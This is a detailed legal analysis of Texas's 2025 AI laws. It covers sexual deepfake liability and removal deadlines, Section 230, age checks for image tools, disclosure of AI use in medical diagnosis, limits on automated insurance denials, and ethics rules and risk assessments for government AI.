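The Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025) lists the 33 members who voted against the final text but does not give their reasons. All 33 were Republicans, and three more Republicans recorded that they would have voted no.

House opponents of SB 441 most likely objected to its new liability for websites and payment companies, since the House also split over HB 3133's duties for platforms. The wider crime was probably not their main objection, because only one representative had opposed the final text of HB 449, the vetoed bill with the same definition.

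Texas Policy Research's *SB 441* is some evidence against that explanation. It recommended a yes vote on the civil-only version, and the group judges bills by principles that include free enterprise and limited government. Some legislators may have accepted the lawsuits but objected to combining them with new crimes.

### Removal deadlines in Texas and federal law

SB 441 requires the owner of a website or app to remove an artificial intimate image within 72 hours of a request from the person depicted. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. If the owner fails to do so, the person depicted can sue for damages.

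Owners must also provide a request system and a clear notice about it. The law sets no minimum size for these two duties and does not limit them to sites where users can post, so read literally, they apply even to a bakery's website. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, and the attorney general can seek an injunction against repeat violators.

HB 3133 applies much more narrowly, because it amends a 2021 law that covers only social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. According to a Texas Legislature analysis, the House version gave platforms 48 hours to confirm a complaint and required an investigation. The Senate's substitute, also published by the Texas Legislature, became law. It requires platforms to confirm a complaint "immediately" and has no express duty to investigate.

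The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. It covers real intimate images as well as fakes. The three laws fit together poorly:

| | SB 441 | HB 3133 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Owners of websites and apps | Largest social media platforms | Mainly sites and apps for user content |
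| Who can complain | Person depicted | Any user | Person depicted or a representative |
| Confirm receipt | No duty | Immediately | No duty |
| Remove the image | 72 hours | No stated deadline | 48 hours |
| Later update | No duty | Within 7 days | No duty |
| Main enforcement | Victim or attorney general | Attorney general | Federal Trade Commission |

A large platform that meets the federal deadline will also meet SB 441's deadline for the same request, but it must still send the immediate confirmation and written update that HB 3133 requires.

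HB 3133 requires a platform to remove reported material before deciding whether the complaint is correct. If the platform then finds that the material is not an explicit deepfake, it "may" restore it, according to the Texas Legislature, but it does not have to do so, notify the person who posted it, or offer an appeal. Someone could therefore get an adult performer's genuine videos taken down by reporting them as deepfakes. The law requires complaints to be made in good faith but sets no penalty for false ones.

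HB 3133 also keeps the intent-to-deceive requirement that SB 441 dropped from the crime in the same week. If a user posts a sexual deepfake labeled "AI-generated", the platform can argue that HB 3133 does not apply, but the user has no such defense under SB 441.

### The Section 230 objection

Section 230 bars treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied it even when a site received a complaint and left the content up. SB 441's damages claim for missing the 72-hour deadline closely resembles the kind of claim that *Zeran* barred. HB 3133's removal duty has the same problem.

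Texas has a better argument for the request systems, notices and status updates, because a platform can provide them without removing anything. Texas can also cite Justice Clarence Thomas, who argued in 2020 that courts had read Section 230 too broadly, including by protecting services that knew about illegal content. But lower courts would have to depart from a long line of decisions to uphold the damages claim on that basis.

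State law may itself block the claim. SB 441 amended a chapter that already exempted online services from claims over intimate visual material that another person provided, and it left that exemption in place. A victim could reply that the exemption does not mention *artificial* intimate visual material, which SB 441 defines separately, and that applying the exemption to it would defeat much of the new removal claim.

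The TAKE IT DOWN Act is safer from this objection because Congress wrote both federal laws, and courts ordinarily follow the later and more specific one. So most victims could still demand removal within 48 hours even if courts refuse to enforce the Texas deadlines. But they would lose the right to sue the platform themselves, since the federal removal rule leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission.

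Section 230 is a weaker defense for nudification applications because it protects services only from liability for content that others provide. A company that helps create content is responsible for its part, and these applications generate the naked body from a clothed photo that the customer supplies.

### HB 581's age checks and consent rule

HB 581 instead limits access to the tools used to make sexual deepfakes. The Texas House committee's analysis of the bill cited a growing number of cases in which children were victims of deepfakes made by their peers.

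HB 581 requires companies that offer a public tool for making sexual material harmful to minors to verify that users are at least 18. They can use digital identification, a government ID or a commercially reasonable method based on transaction records, and they may not keep the identifying information. If the tool can make such material depicting recognizable people, the company must also ensure that each person used as a source is an adult and has consented to the use of their face and body. Unlike SB 441, HB 581 does not require written consent.

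The penalties are up to $10,000 for each day without the required age checks, $10,000 each time a company keeps identifying information, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access because of the violation. Breaking the consent rule can also lead to a penalty, but none of these amounts clearly applies when an adult did not consent. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, but a fine would be hard to calculate.

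The House version of HB 581, as kept by the Texas Legislature, had no exemption for general AI companies, but the Senate added one. A company is exempt from both the age checks and the consent rule if its terms forbid sexual material depicting recognizable people and it takes technical steps to limit such material. The bill's examples of these steps resemble those in SB 441, but HB 581 joins them with "or", so one serious measure may be enough. The exemption does not require the measures to succeed.

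HB 581 extends a 2023 Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The US Supreme Court upheld the 2023 law by 6 to 3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on June 27, 2025, a week after Governor Abbott signed HB 581. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test, because it saw the burden on adults as a side effect of keeping minors from material they have no right to see. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

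The ruling helps HB 581's age checks considerably but leaves some questions open, because HB 581 has no one-third threshold and regulates tools that create images rather than sites that publish them. The Court also had no reason to consider a rule about the consent of the person depicted.

### A nudification app and a general image generator

Suppose a man uploads a coworker's vacation photo to an app that advertises "undress anyone", pays $5 and receives a realistic nude. He has committed a Class A misdemeanor. Under SB 441, his coworker can sue the app's owner without proving that the owner meant to harm her, and she can sue the payment company if it acted recklessly. HB 581 required the app to check his age and ensure that she consented, so an age check alone would not have made the app legal.

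Suppose he gets the same image from a general image generator by wording his request to evade its filters. His liability does not change. The generator is not a nudification application, because the company neither designs nor markets it mainly for that purpose. The company's ban and filters should exempt it from HB 581 and help it establish the criminal defense, but SB 441's civil part has no matching defense. If the company charges for access and ignores repeated warnings that its filters fail, the coworker could argue that it recklessly facilitated the image in exchange for payment.

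These laws are harder to apply to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok alter photos of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. SB 441's rule for nudification applications is a poor fit for a general chatbot, and many of the bikini images would not count as intimate. For images that do, X's decision on January 9 to limit image requests on the network to paying subscribers could strengthen a claim about payment. HB 581's exemption would depend on whether xAI had taken real technical steps at the time, since a ban in xAI's terms is not enough.

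### Impersonation and financial fraud

Two other laws cover deception whether or not it is sexual. Online impersonation was already a crime, and HB 783 lets its victims sue. SB 2373 creates a crime and a civil penalty for using AI-made media or phishing messages to exploit people financially, for example by cloning a grandson's voice to ask for bail money. A fake nude used to extort payment could lead to charges under both SB 2373 and SB 441, depending on how the offender used it.

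### Enforcement

Enforcement of SB 441's criminal provisions depends largely on local prosecutors, who bring most criminal cases in Texas. The attorney general's main powers are civil. Under the 2023 age-check law, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, in February 2024, and the operator of Chaturbate agreed that April to pay $675,000. HB 581 lets his office seek the same penalties against operators of AI tools.

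The attorney general can also act under TRAIGA, which since January 1, 2026, has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing deepfakes that violate the statute SB 441 amended. That wording fits an app that only undresses people in images. It would be very difficult to apply to Grok, which has many other uses, so a case over Grok's images would be stronger under SB 441's removal duties or HB 581.

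## AI in medical care, health insurance and government

SB 1188 lets health care practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. SB 815 forbids health plans' reviewers to use software to decide, even partly, that care is not medically necessary. It probably allows software to recommend a denial if a doctor actually makes the decision. SB 1964 requires state and local government to adopt an AI code of ethics, with stricter rules for systems that affect access to public services. The attorney general's cases over health records have concerned parents' access to their children's files, not AI.

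### Diagnosis with AI under SB 1188

The bill had only one AI rule when Senator Lois Kolkhorst filed it. According to the Texas Legislature, that version required a practitioner who used AI for "diagnostic or other purposes" to check that the resulting information was accurate before entering it in a patient's record. It did not require practitioners to tell patients that they used AI.

The enacted rule covers only diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. The version published by the Texas Legislature allows this use on three conditions:

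- The practitioner stays within the scope of their license, regardless of the AI.
- No other state or federal law restricts or prohibits that particular use.
- The practitioner reviews all records created with AI, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

The practitioner must also disclose the use of AI to patients. The Senate seems to have added this duty, because the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 1188* describes it as part of the text that the House committee didn't amend. The analysis doesn't mention the first two conditions, so the House probably added them on the floor.

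The first condition matters most for practitioners with narrower licenses. A physical therapist, for example, cannot use a diagnostic program to justify a diagnosis that the therapist's license does not permit.

Many clinics use software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's notes. The filed bill would have covered it under "other purposes", but the enacted rule probably doesn't cover software that only writes down what the doctor and patient said. If the draft also suggests a diagnosis or a drug, the doctor is using AI for diagnostic purposes and has to tell the patient.

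The law is less clear about a doctor who uses one AI program to take notes and another to read X-rays. The third condition refers to *all* records created with AI. Read literally, it means the doctor must also review the notes to use the X-ray program lawfully.

### TRAIGA's separate disclosure rule

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has its own disclosure rule for health care. The two rules differ in most respects:

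| | SB 1188 | TRAIGA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI covered | Diagnostic purposes | Any use "in relation to health care service or treatment" |
| Deadline | None stated | Date of first service; in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible |
| Form | None stated | Clear, conspicuous and in plain language; a link is enough |
| Time to correct a violation | None | 60 days |
| Civil penalty per violation | Up to $5,000 if negligent, $25,000 if knowing | $10,000–$12,000 if curable, $80,000–$200,000 if not |

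TRAIGA's rule may be narrower than it looks, because it requires the provider to tell patients that they are "interacting with" an AI system, and patients don't interact with a program that reads their X-rays in another room. *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (Pierce, 2025), an article for the Texas Medical Association, describes the rule as covering cases where the patient interacts with the system. Under that reading, TRAIGA and SB 1188 overlap very little. A chatbot that asks about symptoms before a visit falls under TRAIGA, the X-ray program falls under SB 1188, and note-taking software that listens to the patient could fall under TRAIGA alone.

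TRAIGA's disclosure rule for health care probably binds private clinics as well as public providers, because it refers to "the provider" without limiting the term to public ones. A private clinic might argue that it is exempt because the rule borrows a disclosure written for government agencies, but this is a weak argument.

A clinic can probably satisfy both laws by giving each new patient a notice that lists its uses of AI. If the clinic later starts using a diagnostic program, SB 1188 requires it to tell existing patients too.

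### SB 1188's rules on health records

Most of SB 1188 is about electronic health records. Since January 1, 2026, covered entities, including hospitals and individual practitioners, have had to keep these records physically in the United States or its territories. The law limits access to people who need the information for their work, so a billing contractor in another country could still view records stored in Texas. The bill as filed would have blocked all access from abroad.

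Parents must have immediate and complete access to a minor's record unless another law or a court order restricts it. Each record must also have a space for the patient's biological sex as observed at birth. A provider may change that entry only to correct a clerical error or, in some cases, when the patient has a disorder of sexual development. Any algorithm in the record system that helps with treatment decisions must include the recorded sex. The filed bill would have required such tools to be "based on" the recorded sex. Under the final wording, a tool can also consider other information, such as a transgender patient's hormone treatment.

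The law exempts nursing homes but not the doctors who treat patients there, because its AI rule applies to practitioners wherever they work.

The penalties in the table also apply to violations of the record rules, and using protected health information for financial gain can bring a penalty of up to $250,000. Licensing agencies can suspend or revoke a license after three violations, even if the violations are different. Pierce writes in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access* that the three must be violations "in the same manner", but in the statute that phrase describes how the agency disciplines the provider. The filed bill was harsher and would have removed a provider from Medicaid after a single violation.

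The vote certificates don't record why members of both chambers opposed SB 1188. The opponents more likely objected to the rules on recorded sex and parents' access than to the AI rule, since the AI rule mostly permits what doctors were already doing, and SB 815's stricter limits on AI drew far fewer votes against.

### The attorney general's cases and the Epic suit

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton first used SB 1188 against Austin Diagnostic Clinic, whose record system locked parents out when their child turned 12. His office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Landmark Agreement* cites the law's parental access rule. The clinic agreed to restore full, real-time access except where state or federal law restricts it.

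In December 2025 Paxton sued Epic Systems, the Wisconsin company whose software many hospitals use for their records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market* puts Epic's share of the hospital market at 42%. According to Regulatory Oversight's *Texas Takes Aim at Epic Systems in Sweeping Challenge to EHR* (2025), a law firm's analysis, the suit mainly alleges that Epic blocks competitors by controlling access to patient data, for example by delaying rivals' data requests, and that it sells systems set by default to end parents' access to a child's records at age 12.

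The suit brings its claims under three Texas laws other than SB 1188, on antitrust, deceptive trade practices and the privacy of medical records, according to the Sequoia Project's *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation*. The Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues Major Medical Record Database for Gatekeeping Data* (2025), does accuse Epic of violating SB 1188's parental access rule. But that rule requires a covered entity to ensure access in the systems it *uses*, which describes a hospital better than the company that sold it the software. Epic similarly argues that health care providers, not Epic, decide who has access, according to Medical Economics (2025).

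The suit's future depends partly on the next attorney general. Democrat Nathan Johnson, the senator who co-wrote the failed election bill SB 893, won the office in November 2026, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues reported on December 4, 2026, in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*, that Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits.

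### Automated denials under SB 815

SB 815 regulates utilization review agents, which check whether some kinds of care are medically necessary before a health plan pays for them. The bill's author, Senator Charles Schwertner, is a physician, and the Texas Medical Association backed it.

The committee version of *S.B. No. 815* (Schwertner and Cook, 2025) would have barred agents from using an automated system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" an adverse determination, the formal term for a refusal on medical grounds. Only a licensed professional could have refused care, and if a physician had ordered the care, only a Texas physician in the same or a similar specialty could have refused it. Health plans would also have had to tell patients whether and how they had used AI in any part of the claims process.

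A committee approved that version on March 13, 2025, by 9 votes to 2. The full Senate passed the bill 13 days later without any of these provisions. The House made no changes, so the Senate's text became law. The final wording, published by the Texas Legislature, is shorter and bars agents from letting automated systems "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination." Agents may still use software for administrative support and to detect fraud.

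### Whether software may still recommend a denial

Suppose a patient's doctor orders an MRI scan for back pain. The agent's software compares the request with the plan's criteria and marks it "deny", and a doctor who works for the agent signs the denial.

If that doctor signs without reading the file, the software has in effect made the decision, and the agent has broken the law. The law is harder to apply when the doctor reads the file, considers the recommendation and agrees with it.

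The bill's history suggests that this is legal, because the Senate deleted language in the committee text that would have expressly banned it. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 815* (2025) also reprints a statement of intent that describes a ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a denial, but this is weaker evidence because neither the committee text nor the enacted text contains the word "sole".

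The enacted wording is the best argument against the view that the ban never applies to software that only suggests or recommends. A recommendation that persuades the doctor could count as "partly" making the decision. The law also includes such software in its definition of an automated decision system, which would be odd if the ban never applied to it.

But "partly" could refer to software that settles one element of the decision, such as whether the patient has tried enough physical therapy, and leaves the rest to the doctor. The definition also determines which systems the insurance commissioner can now audit at any time, so including software that only recommends has a purpose even if the ban does not cover it.

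The law probably allows an agent to let software recommend a denial if the doctor examines the case and is free to disagree. Neither a court decision nor the regulator's guidance settles the point. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioners Bulletin B 0003 26* (2026) states that the law prohibits using AI to make an adverse determination, but does not mention recommendations. For consequential decisions in insurance generally, the department expects a person "to review and agree with all decisions before action is taken." This suggests the department accepts AI proposals with human approval, but its bulletin cannot relax the statute's requirements.

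An approval is not an adverse determination, so a cautious agent can avoid the question by having its software either approve a request automatically or send it to a doctor without a recommendation.

Patients will find it hard to tell which method an agent uses. SB 815 requires a refusal notice to give both a description and the source of the criteria, while the earlier law required only one. But because the Senate dropped the AI disclosure, the notice does not have to mention software. A patient can still appeal to an independent reviewer, but the department's audits are more likely to uncover a violation.

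### What SB 1964 requires of government

A 2023 law, HB 2060, set up a temporary council to study state agencies' automated systems. SB 1964 makes this oversight permanent and extends part of it to cities, counties and other local governments. It gives most of the work to DIR, the state's technology agency.

State agencies must list all their AI systems for DIR, with the purpose of each and the steps taken to reduce its risks. Local governments have to review only their heightened scrutiny systems, and they send the results to DIR only if it asks.

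The Texas Department of Information Resources writes a code of ethics for all government AI and minimum standards for heightened scrutiny systems. Both must follow the risk management framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. State and local bodies must adopt both the code and the standards. The standards must require an assessment of a system's security risks and performance before an agency deploys it, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its intended use.

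People who use a public-facing system must see a standardized notice with general information about the system, its data sources and its privacy measures. State agencies must also disclose when someone is interacting with AI, unless a reasonable person would know. That exception has little practical effect, because TRAIGA requires government agencies to disclose the use of AI even when it is obvious.

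### Whether a benefit-scoring tool needs heightened scrutiny

A heightened scrutiny system is one "specifically intended" to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision that significantly affects a person's access to a government service. A factor is controlling if it can alter the outcome, or if an agency relies on it without meaningful human consideration.

Suppose a state agency buys a tool to help process applications for food benefits. The answer depends on what the tool does:

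| Use of the tool | Heightened scrutiny? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects applications that score below 40 | Yes | Makes the decision itself |
| Gives a caseworker a score to consider | Probably | The score can alter the outcome |
| Checks whether pay stubs are missing | No | Narrow procedural task |
| Flags offices whose denial rates have changed | No | Detects changes in decision patterns |

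The disputed case is the tool that scores applicants for a caseworker. Human review of the score does not take the tool out of the category, because the tool only has to be able to alter the outcome. The vendor could point to an exclusion for tools that perform "a preparatory task to an assessment", but scoring an applicant is much closer to the assessment itself than preparatory work such as collecting income records. If the exclusion covered scores, very few tools that advise a human would remain in the category.

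The words "specifically intended" leave a larger gap, because general chatbots are not designed for a particular decision. A caseworker who pastes an application into one and follows its advice may affect the applicant as much as a caseworker who uses a system built for that decision.

If the scoring tool qualifies, the agency or its vendor must also assess the risk of "unlawful harm", which means illegal harm to a member of a protected class, such as a racial group. A tool that wrongly rejects people at random would not cause unlawful harm, though the assessment must also describe the system's limitations. The assessment is confidential and exempt from public records requests, so a rejected applicant can read the general notice but not the agency's account of the tool's weaknesses. Confidentiality may make vendors more candid about flaws, but it prevents outsiders from checking the assessment's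 quality. A county that ran the same tool would have to follow the minimum standards and post the notice, but the provision on assessing unlawful harm mentions only state agencies and their vendors.

### Complaints and penalties for vendors

SB 1964 requires the attorney general to run a web page for complaints about AI systems. The rejected applicant could use it to report that a system unlawfully harmed his "financial livelihood", and could ask DIR for an explanation. The attorney general can then seek an injunction.

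The law sets no fines. A vendor that violates it gets 30 days to fix the problem after a first written notice and another 30 after a second. The agency may void the contract only after that. If a vendor loses more than one contract this way, DIR must refer it to the state comptroller, who may bar it from state work. Being barred could matter far more to a large vendor than a fine, but the vendor would first have to ignore four notices over two contracts.

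### Staff training and the AI division

HB 3512 requires certain state and local employees to take a certified AI course every year. The Department of Information Resources (DIR) must certify at least five programs, which must relate to the employees' duties and teach good practice in using AI.

HB 2818 creates an AI division within the Department of Information Resources to help agencies use generative AI. The division must show how much time and money its projects save compared with traditional systems. HB 2818 and SB 1964 both add sections 2054.704 and 2054.705 to the Government Code, so a citation to either number is ambiguous unless it names the bill.

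### What DIR has done so far

DIR released a draft code of ethics in November 2025, according to Educate Texas' *November 2025 AI Policy Cheat Sheet* (2025). DIR's board adopted the final code and the minimum standards in February 2026. According to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*, which covers the progress DIR reported to its board on May 21, DIR expected state agencies to adopt their own AI ethics policies by August.

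Training moved fastest. By early May, DIR had received 87 applications from training programs, certified 57 and declined 21. The number certified is more than eleven times the legal minimum, and the refusals suggest that DIR was applying a real standard. DIR also published its own free course on April 7. SB 1964 appropriates no money, so DIR has to carry out that law with funds it receives elsewhere in the budget. The members of the law's advisory board are unpaid.

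DIR has also published a template for the public notice, called AI System Facts. Agencies don't have to send their completed notices to DIR, so an incomplete or misleading one may go undetected until somebody complains.

For the inventory, DIR added questions to its 2026 technology survey about which applications use AI, which involve heightened scrutiny and how agencies reduce the risks. Every agency responded, and DIR planned a final report for the fall. Agencies classify their own systems, so the number of heightened scrutiny systems will depend on how they read the definition. For example, an agency that treats scoring as only preparation for a decision will report fewer.

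SB 1964 also set a deadline of November 30, 2026, for the first reports to the Legislature from DIR and the attorney general. DIR must report on its sandbox program, which lets vendors test AI systems with public agencies under relaxed rules. The attorney general must summarize the complaints received, how his office resolved them and any enforcement action. Because the assessments are confidential, the complaint report will be legislators' main evidence on harm from government AI when they next meet in January 2027.
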